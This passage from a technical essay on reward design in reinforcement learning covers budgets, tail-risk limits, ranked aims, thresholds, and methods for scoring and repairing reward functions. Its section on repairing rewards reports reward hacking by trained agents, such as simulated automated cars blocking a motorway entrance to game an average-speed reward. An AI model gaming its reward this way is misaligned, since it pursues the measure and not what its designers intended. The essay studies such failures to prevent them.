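which gives C = 500. A penalty of 499 makes the fast policy best on every trip, and a penalty of 501 makes the careful one best on every trip. At exactly 500, every mixture of the two has the same expected return, so no penalty singles out a crash rate in between.

With a budget of d = 0.02, the car can use the fast policy on a quarter of its trips and the slower one on the rest, because 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.02. Its average progress is then 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85.

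The usual way to find such a solution still involves a penalty, but the algorithm sets it. The agent trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ (lambda) is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round, the algorithm compares the cost with the budget and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d))

The small number η sets the size of the adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation", which rises when the agent exceeds the budget and can fall when the agent stays under it.

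In the example, the agent drives fast while the multiplier λ is below 500. This exceeds the budget by 0.03 crashes per trip, so λ rises by 0.03η per round. When λ is above 500, the agent drives carefully and stays 0.01 under the budget, so λ falls by 0.01η per round. λ therefore stays near 500, and the agent drives fast in about a quarter of the rounds. Averaged over many rounds, this is the right mixture, but a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a car that crashes either 0.05 or 0.01 times per trip.

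Real systems can choose among many intermediate policies, so the swings are usually less abrupt, but they do occur. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes them to delay, because the multiplier depends on accumulated past errors while the policy keeps changing. One remedy is to make λ also depend on the current error and its rate of change. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) finds a different problem, that learned cost estimates tend to be too low, and identifies it as a key reason agents exceed their budgets during training.

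A budget per trip also depends on the horizon. If every trip doubles in length, the fast policy earns 200 points with 0.10 crashes per trip, and the careful one earns 160 with 0.02 (ignoring the distance lost to crashes). The two policies still tie at a penalty of 500, but now only the careful one meets the budget of 0.02. If trips double again, neither policy meets it, and λ rises without limit. The designer can avoid this by setting the budget per kilometre.

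### Rare disasters inside an average

When every crash costs 1, the expected cost is the crash rate, but when costs vary in severity, an acceptable average can include rare, very large costs. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost on 95% of trajectories and a cost of L on the rest. Its expected cost is 0.05·L, so it meets a budget of 25 even when L is 500. The constraint then treats it the same as a policy that costs 25 on every trajectory.

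Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, add that the best policy under an average budget may combine rare catastrophic behaviour with excessive caution the rest of the time. The mixture of fast and careful driving is a mild case. Its average crash rate is acceptable, but every fourth trip carries five times the risk of each of the other three.

A common solution is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of trajectories. For the worst 5%, the CVaR is 500 for the policy with rare disasters and 25 for the steady one, so a limit of 25 rules out the first policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes uses in managing investments and planning medical treatment, where a rare side effect may be fatal.

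Moghimi and Ávila Pires use a related limit on the average amount by which a trajectory's cost exceeds the budget. A trajectory below the budget counts as 0, so it cannot offset one that goes over. They tested this limit with a budget of 25 on CarGoal1, in which a simulated car has to reach goals while keeping its cost low. They trained some agents for a range of budgets at once and others for this budget alone.

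| Limit on | Budgets in training | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Many | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Excess cost | Many | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
| Average cost | One | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Excess cost | One | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

Each row covers five training runs with 1,000 test episodes per run. All four agents meet the budget on average, but about a third of episodes exceed it when the limit is on average cost. Among the agents trained for many budgets, the stricter limit lowers the return by only 2%. Among those trained for one budget, it almost eliminates overruns but lowers the return by 18%.

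A limit of this kind requires the agent to remember how much it has used. An agent that has used 24 of its 25 units should act differently from one that has used none, even in the same position on the road. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore add the running cost to the state. This also lets a user change the budget after training by adjusting the running cost's starting value.

The main objection to tail limits is that the tail contains very little data. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 trips, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 simulated trips contain none. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that estimates based on CVaR or on counting violations break down when violations are rare. They use Cantelli's inequality instead, which needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost:

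P(cost ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²)

For a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of 25, the bound is 25/(25 + 225) = 10%. If the costs followed a bell curve, the true probability would be 0.13%. The method is stable, but it can make an agent far more cautious than the limit requires.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to extrapolate from moderately bad outcomes to extreme ones. The extrapolation is reasonable if disasters are larger versions of near misses, but it would not help with a brake failure unlike anything in the data.

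Hou and colleagues train five separate cost predictors and penalise actions on which they disagree, since disagreement often indicates a lack of data. In 175 training runs on five simulated tasks, no other method had both a higher average return and a lower CVaR on any task. That is a modest standard, because a method with the highest average return would meet it however high its CVaR was. Hou and colleagues say that the penalty does not guarantee safety.

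### Late crashes

Many constrained formulations discount costs as well as rewards, which understates any harm that comes late. At γ = 0.99, a crash after 300 steps counts as 0.049 of a crash. A policy that crashes on 40% of its trips, always after 300 steps, therefore has a discounted cost of 0.0196 and satisfies a limit of 0.02.

The obvious fix is to leave costs undiscounted. Moghimi and Ávila Pires keep an undiscounted running total of costs and report that a discounted version performed substantially worse.

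*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability that the agent leaves a set of safe states at any point in the episode. This differs from a limit on summed cost, even without discounting. Suppose one policy spends one step in the oncoming lane on 10% of trips, and another spends ten steps there on 1% of trips. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per trip, but the first is ten times as likely to have an unsafe trip.

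Mestres and colleagues trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, then ran them on the real machines without further training. They acknowledge that this practical version does not meet some assumptions of their theory. The chance of leaving the safe set also still grows with the length of the episode. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance is 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 18.1% over 2,000 steps.

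### Limits at every state

If a designer limits only the total cost, a low cost at one step can offset an excess at another. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that even the best policy under such a limit may break the intended rule on individual trajectories. Limiting the cost at each step instead prevents this offsetting, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) notes.

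*FISAR* (2020) shows that a limit on summed costs can express a rule that must hold at every step. Each step has a cost of 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the costs are summed without discounting over a finite horizon, and the budget is 0. The total then stays within the budget only if no step breaks the rule.

Several methods solve the problem without estimating a long sum of costs. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) gives every step a safety value that is negative when the agent breaks the rule. For a car, this value could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus one metre. The program then predicts whether the lowest future value will be positive or negative. This is simpler than predicting the sum, and the designer doesn't have to tune a limit on total cost. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network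 to learn a separate multiplier for each state, so the penalty for a violation can be higher at a busy junction than on an empty road.

Both *Safe Score Matching* and the multiplier network assume that an action in a given state always has the same result. Real roads involve chance, so almost any drive has some risk of a crash. A rule that no crash may ever happen therefore leaves the car parked, as does absolute priority for safety. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys such methods and describes trade-offs between safety and reward, and between strong guarantees and the ability to handle large problems. Limits at every state work better for quantities the car largely controls, such as its speed or its distance from the vehicle in front, than for collisions.

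### Aims ranked in order

A designer can rank the aims instead of giving each one a weight or a budget. The agent then compares policies on the first aim and uses the second only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that ranks safety above reward and can go left or right. In one state, the left route is safer but the right one offers more reward, so the agent goes left. In another, the routes are equally safe, so it goes right for the greater reward.

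Ranking the aims removes the need to choose a budget and can simplify the solution. In the example of the two driving policies, the best solution under a budget has to switch between fast and careful driving, while under a strict ranking it is the careful policy.

The objection to absolute priority is that no gain in progress, however large, can justify any increase in crash risk. This is also why no finite penalty can reproduce it. Estimation error makes the problem worse. If an agent estimates two crash rates as 0.0100 and 0.0101, the difference may be noise, but an agent following a strict order will still choose the option with the lower estimate. Exact ties almost never happen, so the second aim has hardly any effect.

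Shakerinava and colleagues mention an algorithm by Wray and colleagues that lets each aim fall short of its best achievable value by a set amount, called the slack. The designer again has to choose this number. In the example, a slack of 0.01 crashes per trip above the lowest achievable rate gives the same budget of 0.02 as before.

Ordinary multi-objective methods are poorly suited to objectives with a strict order of priority. According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), they would have to compute a dense sample of the possible trade-offs and then filter it, which becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows.

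Attempts to build a priority order into a single reward can also go wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores them on a checklist of nine yes-or-no items. Five items, including feasibility and method, are primary. If a response meets at least four of them, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all items it meets, which gives the model more to learn from early in training. A response that meets only three primary items but all four others therefore gets a reward of 7, while one that meets all five primary items gets 5.

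A response that meets all five primary items therefore scores 5, while one that misses two of them but meets all four secondary items scores 3 + 4 = 7. If the model improves the weaker response to meet a fourth primary item, the reward drops from 7 to 4. Counting each primary item as 5 points and each secondary item as 1 would keep the intended order, because four secondary items add up to less than one primary item. For a short checklist, a weighted sum with suitable weights can therefore express the priority.

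The right order of aims may also change with the situation. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) lets the context determine the ranking. Its algorithm computes a policy for each context and combines them so that the agent does not get stuck cycling between contexts. The paper reports tests in simulation and on a mobile robot, and notes that deciding which aim comes first in which context is partly an ethical question.

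### Thresholds and diminishing value

People often want enough of something rather than as much as possible. A designer can express this by adding up the rewards and then applying a function to the total. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining company that has promised its customers a fixed amount and can either dig as usual or gamble on exploration.

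Suppose, for illustration, that the contract is for 100 tonnes and each tonne sells for 1. Digging as usual yields 100 tonnes. Exploration yields either 300 tonnes or nothing, with equal probability. Breaking the contract costs 60 in penalties and an unknown amount h in lost reputation. Exploration is then worth

150 − 0.5 × (60 + h)

which equals the 100 from digging as usual when h = 40. Vamplew and colleagues propose training policies for many values of h at once, so that managers can compare the results and choose, instead of having to estimate the harm in advance.

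A threshold can give different results depending on whether it is applied before or after averaging. Exploration yields 150 tonnes on average, which is more than the contract requires, so a threshold applied to the average shows no breach, even though the company would break the contract half the time. Vamplew and colleagues therefore recommend applying the function to each episode when each episode matters, and to the average only when people care about the average.

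They also suggest a function that falls once the agent has enough:

u = −|ω − total|

where ω (omega) is the desired amount. This discourages an agent from gathering more than it needs, but one that overshot by accident would have a reason to throw the surplus away.

Diminishing value is a smoother alternative to a threshold. Let P be the total reward for progress in a drive, and let its value be

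50 × (1 − e^(−P/50))

This never reaches 50, so a crash penalty of 51 ranks every drive that ends in a crash below staying parked, however long the drive. With this formula, a small, finite penalty is therefore enough to eliminate the break-even length. The drawback is that further progress adds little reward on long trips. After 200 points of progress, another point is worth only about 0.018, so a small penalty for fuel or time could make the car stop short of its destination.

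The function has to apply to the total reward. Taking the square root of each step's reward, for example, would still leave every step with a positive reward, so the sum would eventually exceed any fixed penalty.

In an essay on reinforcement learning with several aims, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert give gains diminishing value and losses an exponentially growing penalty. They report that their agent solved BreakableBottles, a toy problem about avoiding unwanted side effects, faster than an agent that first had to reach a safety threshold. The essay gives no figures, and one toy problem is weak evidence for nonlinear totals. The CarGoal1 experiment is stronger evidence, since the excess over a budget is also a nonlinear function of the total cost.

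Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the aims still need a common scale, or one will dominate the others. A commenter on the essay objects that combining several totals with a fixed formula is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. The commenter thinks the real advantage of keeping the totals separate is that a person can inspect them and change the formula while the agent is running.

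Like the limit on excess cost, a nonlinear total may require the agent to remember its past rewards, as Vamplew and colleagues explain. Adding shaping rewards can also distort the result. In the corridor example, potential-based shaping raises the return of a direct run from 10 to 13, which would put it above a threshold of 12. Vamplew and colleagues suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate aim.

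### Rewarding only the final outcome

If the agent receives a single reward at the end, small rewards cannot accumulate. Suppose a car gets 1 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −K for crashing. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when the probability of arriving safely is K/(1 + K), regardless of how many steps the drive takes. A drive that crashes after an hour has the same return as one that crashes after a minute.

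The length of the trip still affects how much risk the reward allows per kilometre. K = 199.5 corresponds to one collision per 2,000 km on a 10-kilometre commute but one per 4,000 km on a 20-kilometre commute, so the designer has to roughly halve K for the longer commute to keep the standard the same.

The language-model experiments offer the clearest comparison with summed per-step rewards. When Gao and colleagues trained a maths model, rewarding only the final answer worked far better than adding uncorrected step scores to that reward, and about as well as adding corrected step scores.

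The main objection is that such a sparse reward gives an untrained model almost nothing to learn from. The maths model already solved a quarter of its problems before this training, so its success does not show that a car could learn to drive this way from scratch. An outcome reward also leaves out everything that happens on the way unless the designer includes it in the outcome. For example, a car rewarded only for arriving gets the same score whether it drives straight there or takes three hours of needless detours.

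### Tests on whole trajectories

Test-driven reinforcement learning extends the idea of judging outcomes to several aims. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2026) ask the designer to write two sets of tests that take a complete trajectory as input. Pass-or-fail tests define the goal, such as a walking robot averaging at least 8 metres per second. Indicative tests return a number, such as the speed itself, to guide learning. The designer sets thresholds but no weights.

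The program compares pairs of trajectories in a fixed order:

1. If both pass every test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests wins.
3. If the numbers are equal, the program compares the results test by test, starting with the test that past trajectories passed least often.
4. If these results are identical too, the indicative tests decide, starting with the measure that has improved least.

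From these comparisons, the program learns a return for each trajectory, then per-step rewards that add up to that return. An ordinary algorithm trains the agent on those rewards. This method still sums rewards, but the program fits them to judgements of whole trajectories, whereas a designer usually guesses them one step at a time.

The most informative experiment used Walker-Run, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run fast while staying upright. The handwritten reward gives standing height three times the weight of an upright torso. The paper's extended version reports these averages over ten test runs, here for one of the two variants of the method:

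| Measure | Target | Handwritten reward | Test-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness (cosine of the torso angle) | at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Torso height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| Speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 |

The handwritten reward produced a robot that was more upright than necessary but too low. The robot trained with the test-driven method was less upright but still upright enough, and it met the height target at almost the same speed. Neither robot reached the target speed. Across all four tasks, the handwritten rewards met four of eight targets and the test-driven method met five, with this robot's height accounting for the difference.

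Choosing thresholds doesn't remove the trade-offs either. With a target speed of 8, tightening the uprightness threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 reduced the robot's speed from 7.34 to 5.55. In the table above, the targets of 8 and 0.9 gave 6.78 instead of 7.34, which suggests that results vary by about half a metre per second between runs.

Counting passed tests brings back a fault of weighted sums, because passes on less important tests can outweigh a failure on a more important one. Suppose a car is tested on speed, comfort, lane-keeping and collision avoidance. A drive that crashes but passes the other three tests beats a safe drive that fails on speed and comfort. The count gives every test equal weight, so a designer who wants collisions to matter more would have to compare drives on collision avoidance first.

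The comparisons also do not determine how much risk is acceptable, because they rank completed trajectories. In the three-drives example, such a ranking could not determine the size of the crash penalty. The stated goal is for every trajectory to pass every test, which is impossible on a road where some crashes are unavoidable. The agent's tolerance for crashes then depends on the numbers the program happened to learn, and the designer would have to compare gambles to measure that tolerance.

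## Choosing the weights and measuring agreement with people

Budgets, priorities and thresholds all require the designer to choose numbers. Most designers do this by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward function and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function this way. Designers who work this way judge a reward function by the behaviour of a trained agent, which also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings.

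### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

Booth and colleagues used Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water task described earlier, to measure how much the algorithm matters. Food and water are in different corners of a small grid. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

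They trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. A reward function's success under one setting therefore barely predicted its success under another.

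A new discount factor can change both which policy a reward function ranks highest and how fast the agent learns, so either could explain the discount result. Changing the algorithm is a cleaner test. Booth and colleagues tested four algorithms on 107 reward functions that practitioners had written. The most extreme result came from a function that gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for only hungry, 0.5 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. Agents trained with the DDQN algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger out of a possible million, while those trained with A2C averaged 107. Extreme results picked from many usually shrink when repeated. This one did, but over 30 further runs DDQN still averaged about 139,000 steps and A2C about 15,000.

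Only one pair of algorithms, PPO and A2C, had rankings with a tau above 0.2. For both, the best reward function was the plain measure of the task, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

### What experts do in an hour

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 practitioners, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of these practitioners, 53% chose a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. The share of reward functions that were valid was 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

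Most participants set the numbers by ranking single states, as described earlier, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One who did warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water to collect it, but still gave that state a reward of 0.5. This reward function worked when the food was three steps from the water, but at nine steps the best policy was to stay hungry. The chance of becoming thirsty on the way is 27% over three steps and 61% over nine, so the agent is more likely to lose the 0.5 per step on the longer walk.

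Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded one that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of the 15 replaced rewards of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 with −5, 15, 5 and 100. With DDQN, the total number of steps without hunger fell from 138,092 to 1,031. The new rewards divided by 100 are close to the old ones, so their size probably hurt DDQN's performance more than any change in the ranking did.

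These results all come from one small grid, and they do not show that people would do better stating the task another way. In *Goals vs. Rewards* (2025), Rani, Booth and Sreedharan asked people without AI expertise to direct an agent by naming goals or by setting rewards. Participants strongly preferred goals but were equally good at both.

### Scoring a reward function against a ranking

A designer can test a reward function without training anything by comparing its returns with a person's judgements. The 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues turns this comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or gambles over them, and the designer calculates their returns. For each pair, the two rankings agree, disagree or contain a tie. The score is a version of Kendall's tau:

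σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the reward function and the person's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1. In the three-drives example with the added gamble, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

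The score depends heavily on which trajectories the person ranks. Suppose a car earns 1 per step of progress and loses 50 for a crash, and a person ranks a safe arrival first, staying parked second and a crash last. The table shows tests of this reward function on routes of 40 and 200 steps, with the crash halfway along each.

| | 40-step route | 200-step route |
|---|---|---|
| Return for a safe arrival | 40 | 200 |
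| Return for staying parked | 0 | 0 |
| Return for a crash | 20 − 50 = −30 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Pairs in the person's order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Score | 1 | 1/3 |

A reward function that ranks a crash above a parked car on long drives would still get a perfect score if the designer tested only short drives. If the crash came after exactly 50 steps, it would tie with parking, and the score would be 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82.

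The returns also have to use the discount factor used in training, because discounting shortens the break-even length. Without discounting, a crash after 45 steps ranks below parking and the score is 1, but at γ = 0.99 the crash ranks above parking and the score is 1/3.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that differ in kind, and generate theirs with agents partly trained on different reward functions. On Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, which suggests that people may not need to rank many. But every episode in this task lasts 200 steps, so the result does not show that 12 trajectories are enough when lengths vary. For driving, the designer should deliberately include crashes near the end of the longest route.

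The score also gives every pair equal weight. In a test with 100 pairs and no ties, one reversed pair lowers the score only to 0.98, whether it involves a slightly rough ride or a fatal crash. The list of reversed pairs is more useful than the score for finding a fault.

### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two finished reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the scores, and 95% when they saw the scores and a plot of the rankings. They also reported less mental effort with the scores.

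This test was nearly as easy as it could be. The researchers used the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger, both to produce the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories and to decide which reward function was better. A high score was therefore an almost direct indication of the better reward function. Real experts make mistakes and need time to produce a ranking, and the researchers accounted for neither. Choosing between two finished reward functions is also easier than writing one.

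The 2026 follow-up by Muslimani and colleagues removes some of these limits. Another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of Lunar Lander from scratch to match the judgements of one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. The practitioners saw 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, all 11 saw the return of each trajectory, and six also saw the score.

Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it, while Lunar Lander's default weights land the craft every time. The difference between the groups is statistically significant but fragile. The second group had five people, so a mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 is possible only if one person's weights worked almost perfectly and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person in that group had found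 weights that worked, the gap would have nearly halved. Participants with the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it.

### Learning weights from the same judgements

Since tuning by hand is slow, a program can search for the weights. The usual method assumes that a person who compares two trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂ prefers the first with probability

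1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

and looks for the rewards that make the person's answers most likely. Muslimani and colleagues instead maximise a smooth version of their score, Soft-TAC. It is the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(α·(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, and a large α brings the average close to the original score.

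Under the usual method, the penalty for a misranked pair grows the further it is from the person's order, so a few mistaken answers can distort the weights. Under Soft-TAC the penalty levels off, so badly misranked pairs have little effect on the weights. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers preferred whichever of two drives had the shorter lap time, and used each method to learn the weight for progress along the track. The usual method produced a weight of 0.5 and a car that averaged 277.7 seconds per lap. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and a car that averaged 270.7 seconds per lap.

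On Lunar Lander, agents landed 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with the usual method, a difference that could be due to chance. On Hopper, where separate models learned from the ratings of several people, the two methods scored nearly the same, with 1,011 and 991 points. Agents trained on Hopper's true reward scored 2,540, so neither method came close to recovering that reward.

Ignoring badly misranked pairs could be a drawback especially for summed rewards. With α = 1, a pair misranked by 5 points has less than a thousandth of the influence of a tied pair. A long drive with a crash can outrank a parked car by hundreds of points, and Soft-TAC cannot distinguish this fault in the reward function from a person's careless answer. A program that starts from small weights may never make such large errors, but one that starts from a designer's faulty reward function could be unable to correct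 them.

### Distances between reward functions

If the correct reward function is already known, a program can compare another one with it directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC for this. It first puts both reward functions into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. Then it takes a sample of steps, calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards, and converts it to a distance:

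D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and at most 1.

Gleave and colleagues object to judging a reward function by watching an agent trained on it. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent goes to A and appears to do what the user wants. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome. Comparing the learned reward function directly with the user's would expose the difference beforehand.

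A small distance guarantees less when the task is long. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. The bound is proportional to D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance and γ is the discount factor, so for the same distance it is ten times larger at γ = 0.999 than at γ = 0.99.

Rare crashes also cause difficulty, because the correlation depends on how often they occur in the sample. Suppose the correct reward function gives 1 for a step of progress, 0 for standing still and −5,000 for a crash, but the designer set the crash reward to −50. Half the sampled steps make progress. Leaving aside the removal of shaping, the distance is 0.15 if one step in 1,000 is a crash and 0.38 if one in 10,000 is. The designer cannot tell from either figure that the break-even length is 50 steps instead of 5,000.

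*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists adding a constant to every reward among the changes that leave both EPIC and the best policy unaffected. This is true of tasks that never end, but in the delivery-robot example, adding −1 to every reward made falling down the stairs the best run. The EPIC distance between the changed reward function and the original would be 0 if the sample contained only steps before the end of an episode. The distance would reflect the change only if the sample also included steps in the terminal state, where the reward stays at 0.

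EPIC's standard form also requires rewards for steps that cannot happen, such as a car jumping from one town to another. Gleave and colleagues defend this by arguing that such steps may become possible in a different environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function gives unreliable values for steps unlike its training data, and instead accounts for the environment's dynamics.

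All these distances require a reference reward function to compare against. A designer who had the correct reward function would normally just use it, so the distances are mainly useful for testing reward-learning methods on tasks where the correct function is known. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when it isn't known, a researcher could still group learned reward functions by distance and trust the largest group. But that group could be wrong if the methods that produced it share a false assumption.

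### Narrowing the weights by questions

Instead of scoring finished weights, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use comparisons to rule weights out. The designer first asks why each aim matters until only fundamental ones remain, then chooses a measurement for each, such as trip duration in seconds. The reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of its measurements. If x_A and x_B list the measurements of two trajectories and w lists the weights, then preferring A to B means

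w · (x_A − x_B) ≥ 0

Each choice of n weights is a point in n-dimensional space. The inequality divides that space in two along a flat boundary, and the program discards the side that contradicts the answer. It then generates a new pair of trajectories whose boundary cuts through the middle of the remaining region.

With a single unknown weight, this means repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose a step of progress is worth 1 and the penalty for scraping a bumper lies between 0 and 10,000. The program asks whether the person would rather stay parked or make 5,000 steps of progress and scrape the bumper. If the person would stay parked, the penalty is above 5,000, and the next question uses 7,500 steps. Ten answers narrow the range to about 10 points. With more weights, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and only logarithmically with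 the precision required.

Shi and Knox report no experiment with people or in simulation. Their guarantee that the answers never conflict also doesn't ensure that the answers are correct. Each question divides the remaining weights, so either answer leaves some of them, and the program never returns to a discarded region. Suppose the right penalty for the scrape is 2,000, but the person answers the first question wrongly and the program rules out every penalty up to 5,000. Each later correct answer points to a lower penalty, so the program settles just above 5,000 without any sign of a contradiction. It has no procedure for finding or undoing such a mistake. A designer could repeat the early questions at the end, which would take little time because there are so few of them.

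If a serious crash replaced the scrape, most people would stay parked however much progress the program offered, so each answer would raise the penalty until it reached the limit the designer had set in advance. Questions about gambles would avoid this problem. The average measurements of a gamble fit into the same inequality, so the designer could ask what crash risk a person would accept for a given trip.

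Some of the measurements are not sums of per-step values. For peak acceleration, which Shi and Knox suggest as a measure of collisions, the agent's state would have to record the highest value so far, as in the worst-step example.

### Repairing a faulty reward

A designer often has a reward function that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep it and learn a correction for each step:

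repaired reward = original reward + g

They argue that many cases of reward hacking arise because people misjudge how small rewards add up, and that correcting a few kinds of step may be enough.

In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward function and asks a person to compare the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. It then fits g to all the answers so far. Two more terms limit what g can change. One keeps g near 0 on pairs that the original reward function already ranked correctly. The other applies to misranked pairs and makes the program lower the reward of the worse trajectory rather than raise that of the better one. Both terms fade over the rounds in case the assumptions behind them are wrong.

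The car with a crash penalty of 50 shows why the terms help. A drive that crashes after 100 steps has a return of 50, which ranks it above staying parked, but a person prefers the parked car. The program could fix this pair by subtracting more than 0.5 from the reward for each step of progress or by adding more than 50 to the crash penalty. Safe drives already rank above parking, so the term for correctly ranked pairs discourages changes to the progress reward, and the program mostly changes the crash penalty. But a penalty just over 100 corrects the ranking only for crashes within the first 100 steps or so. Correcting it for later crashes requires further comparisons, which later rounds supply only if the agent or the reference policy produces such drives.

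Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks whose reward functions had known faults. In the traffic task, a reward for average speed led automated cars to block a motorway entrance. After two corrections, the method equalled the best alternative on this task and did better than every alternative on the other three. The alternatives included learning a reward function from scratch and a similar correction method by Cao and colleagues that lacks the two additional terms. On a task of giving insulin to patients with diabetes, longer training with the repaired reward function eventually led to worse results.

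A program, not people, generated the answers from each task's true reward function, with some random errors, because collecting enough expert judgements would have cost too much. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the agent's policy, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers based on how far each trajectory falls short of the best decisions, whereas the simulated answers were based on returns.

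### What people judge in a short clip

Many methods learn rewards from comparisons between short segments of trajectories, and most assume that people favour the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how much a segment's decisions reduce the return that was available. Without chance events or discounting,

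regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V(end))

where V is the best return available from a state. An optimal segment has a regret of 0.

Suppose an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both sums are −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people choose each segment half the time. But the agent also has to undo the two steps away from the goal, so that segment has a regret of 4. If the earlier formula uses negative regret instead of return, it predicts that people choose the segment towards the goal 98% of the time.

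In another example from Knox and colleagues, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first has the larger sum of rewards, because the scrape loses reward and the crash is not in the segment. Most viewers would presumably prefer the second. A program that inferred rewards as if viewers were comparing sums would have to give progress too little reward or scrapes too small a penalty to match that preference.

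When Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons in a grid world, regret predicted them better than summed reward. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to policies that matched people's preferences better. Knox and colleagues also prove that even unlimited comparisons based on summed reward may fail to identify a suitable reward function when trajectories can differ in length. The tests with equal-length clips described earlier had a similar problem.

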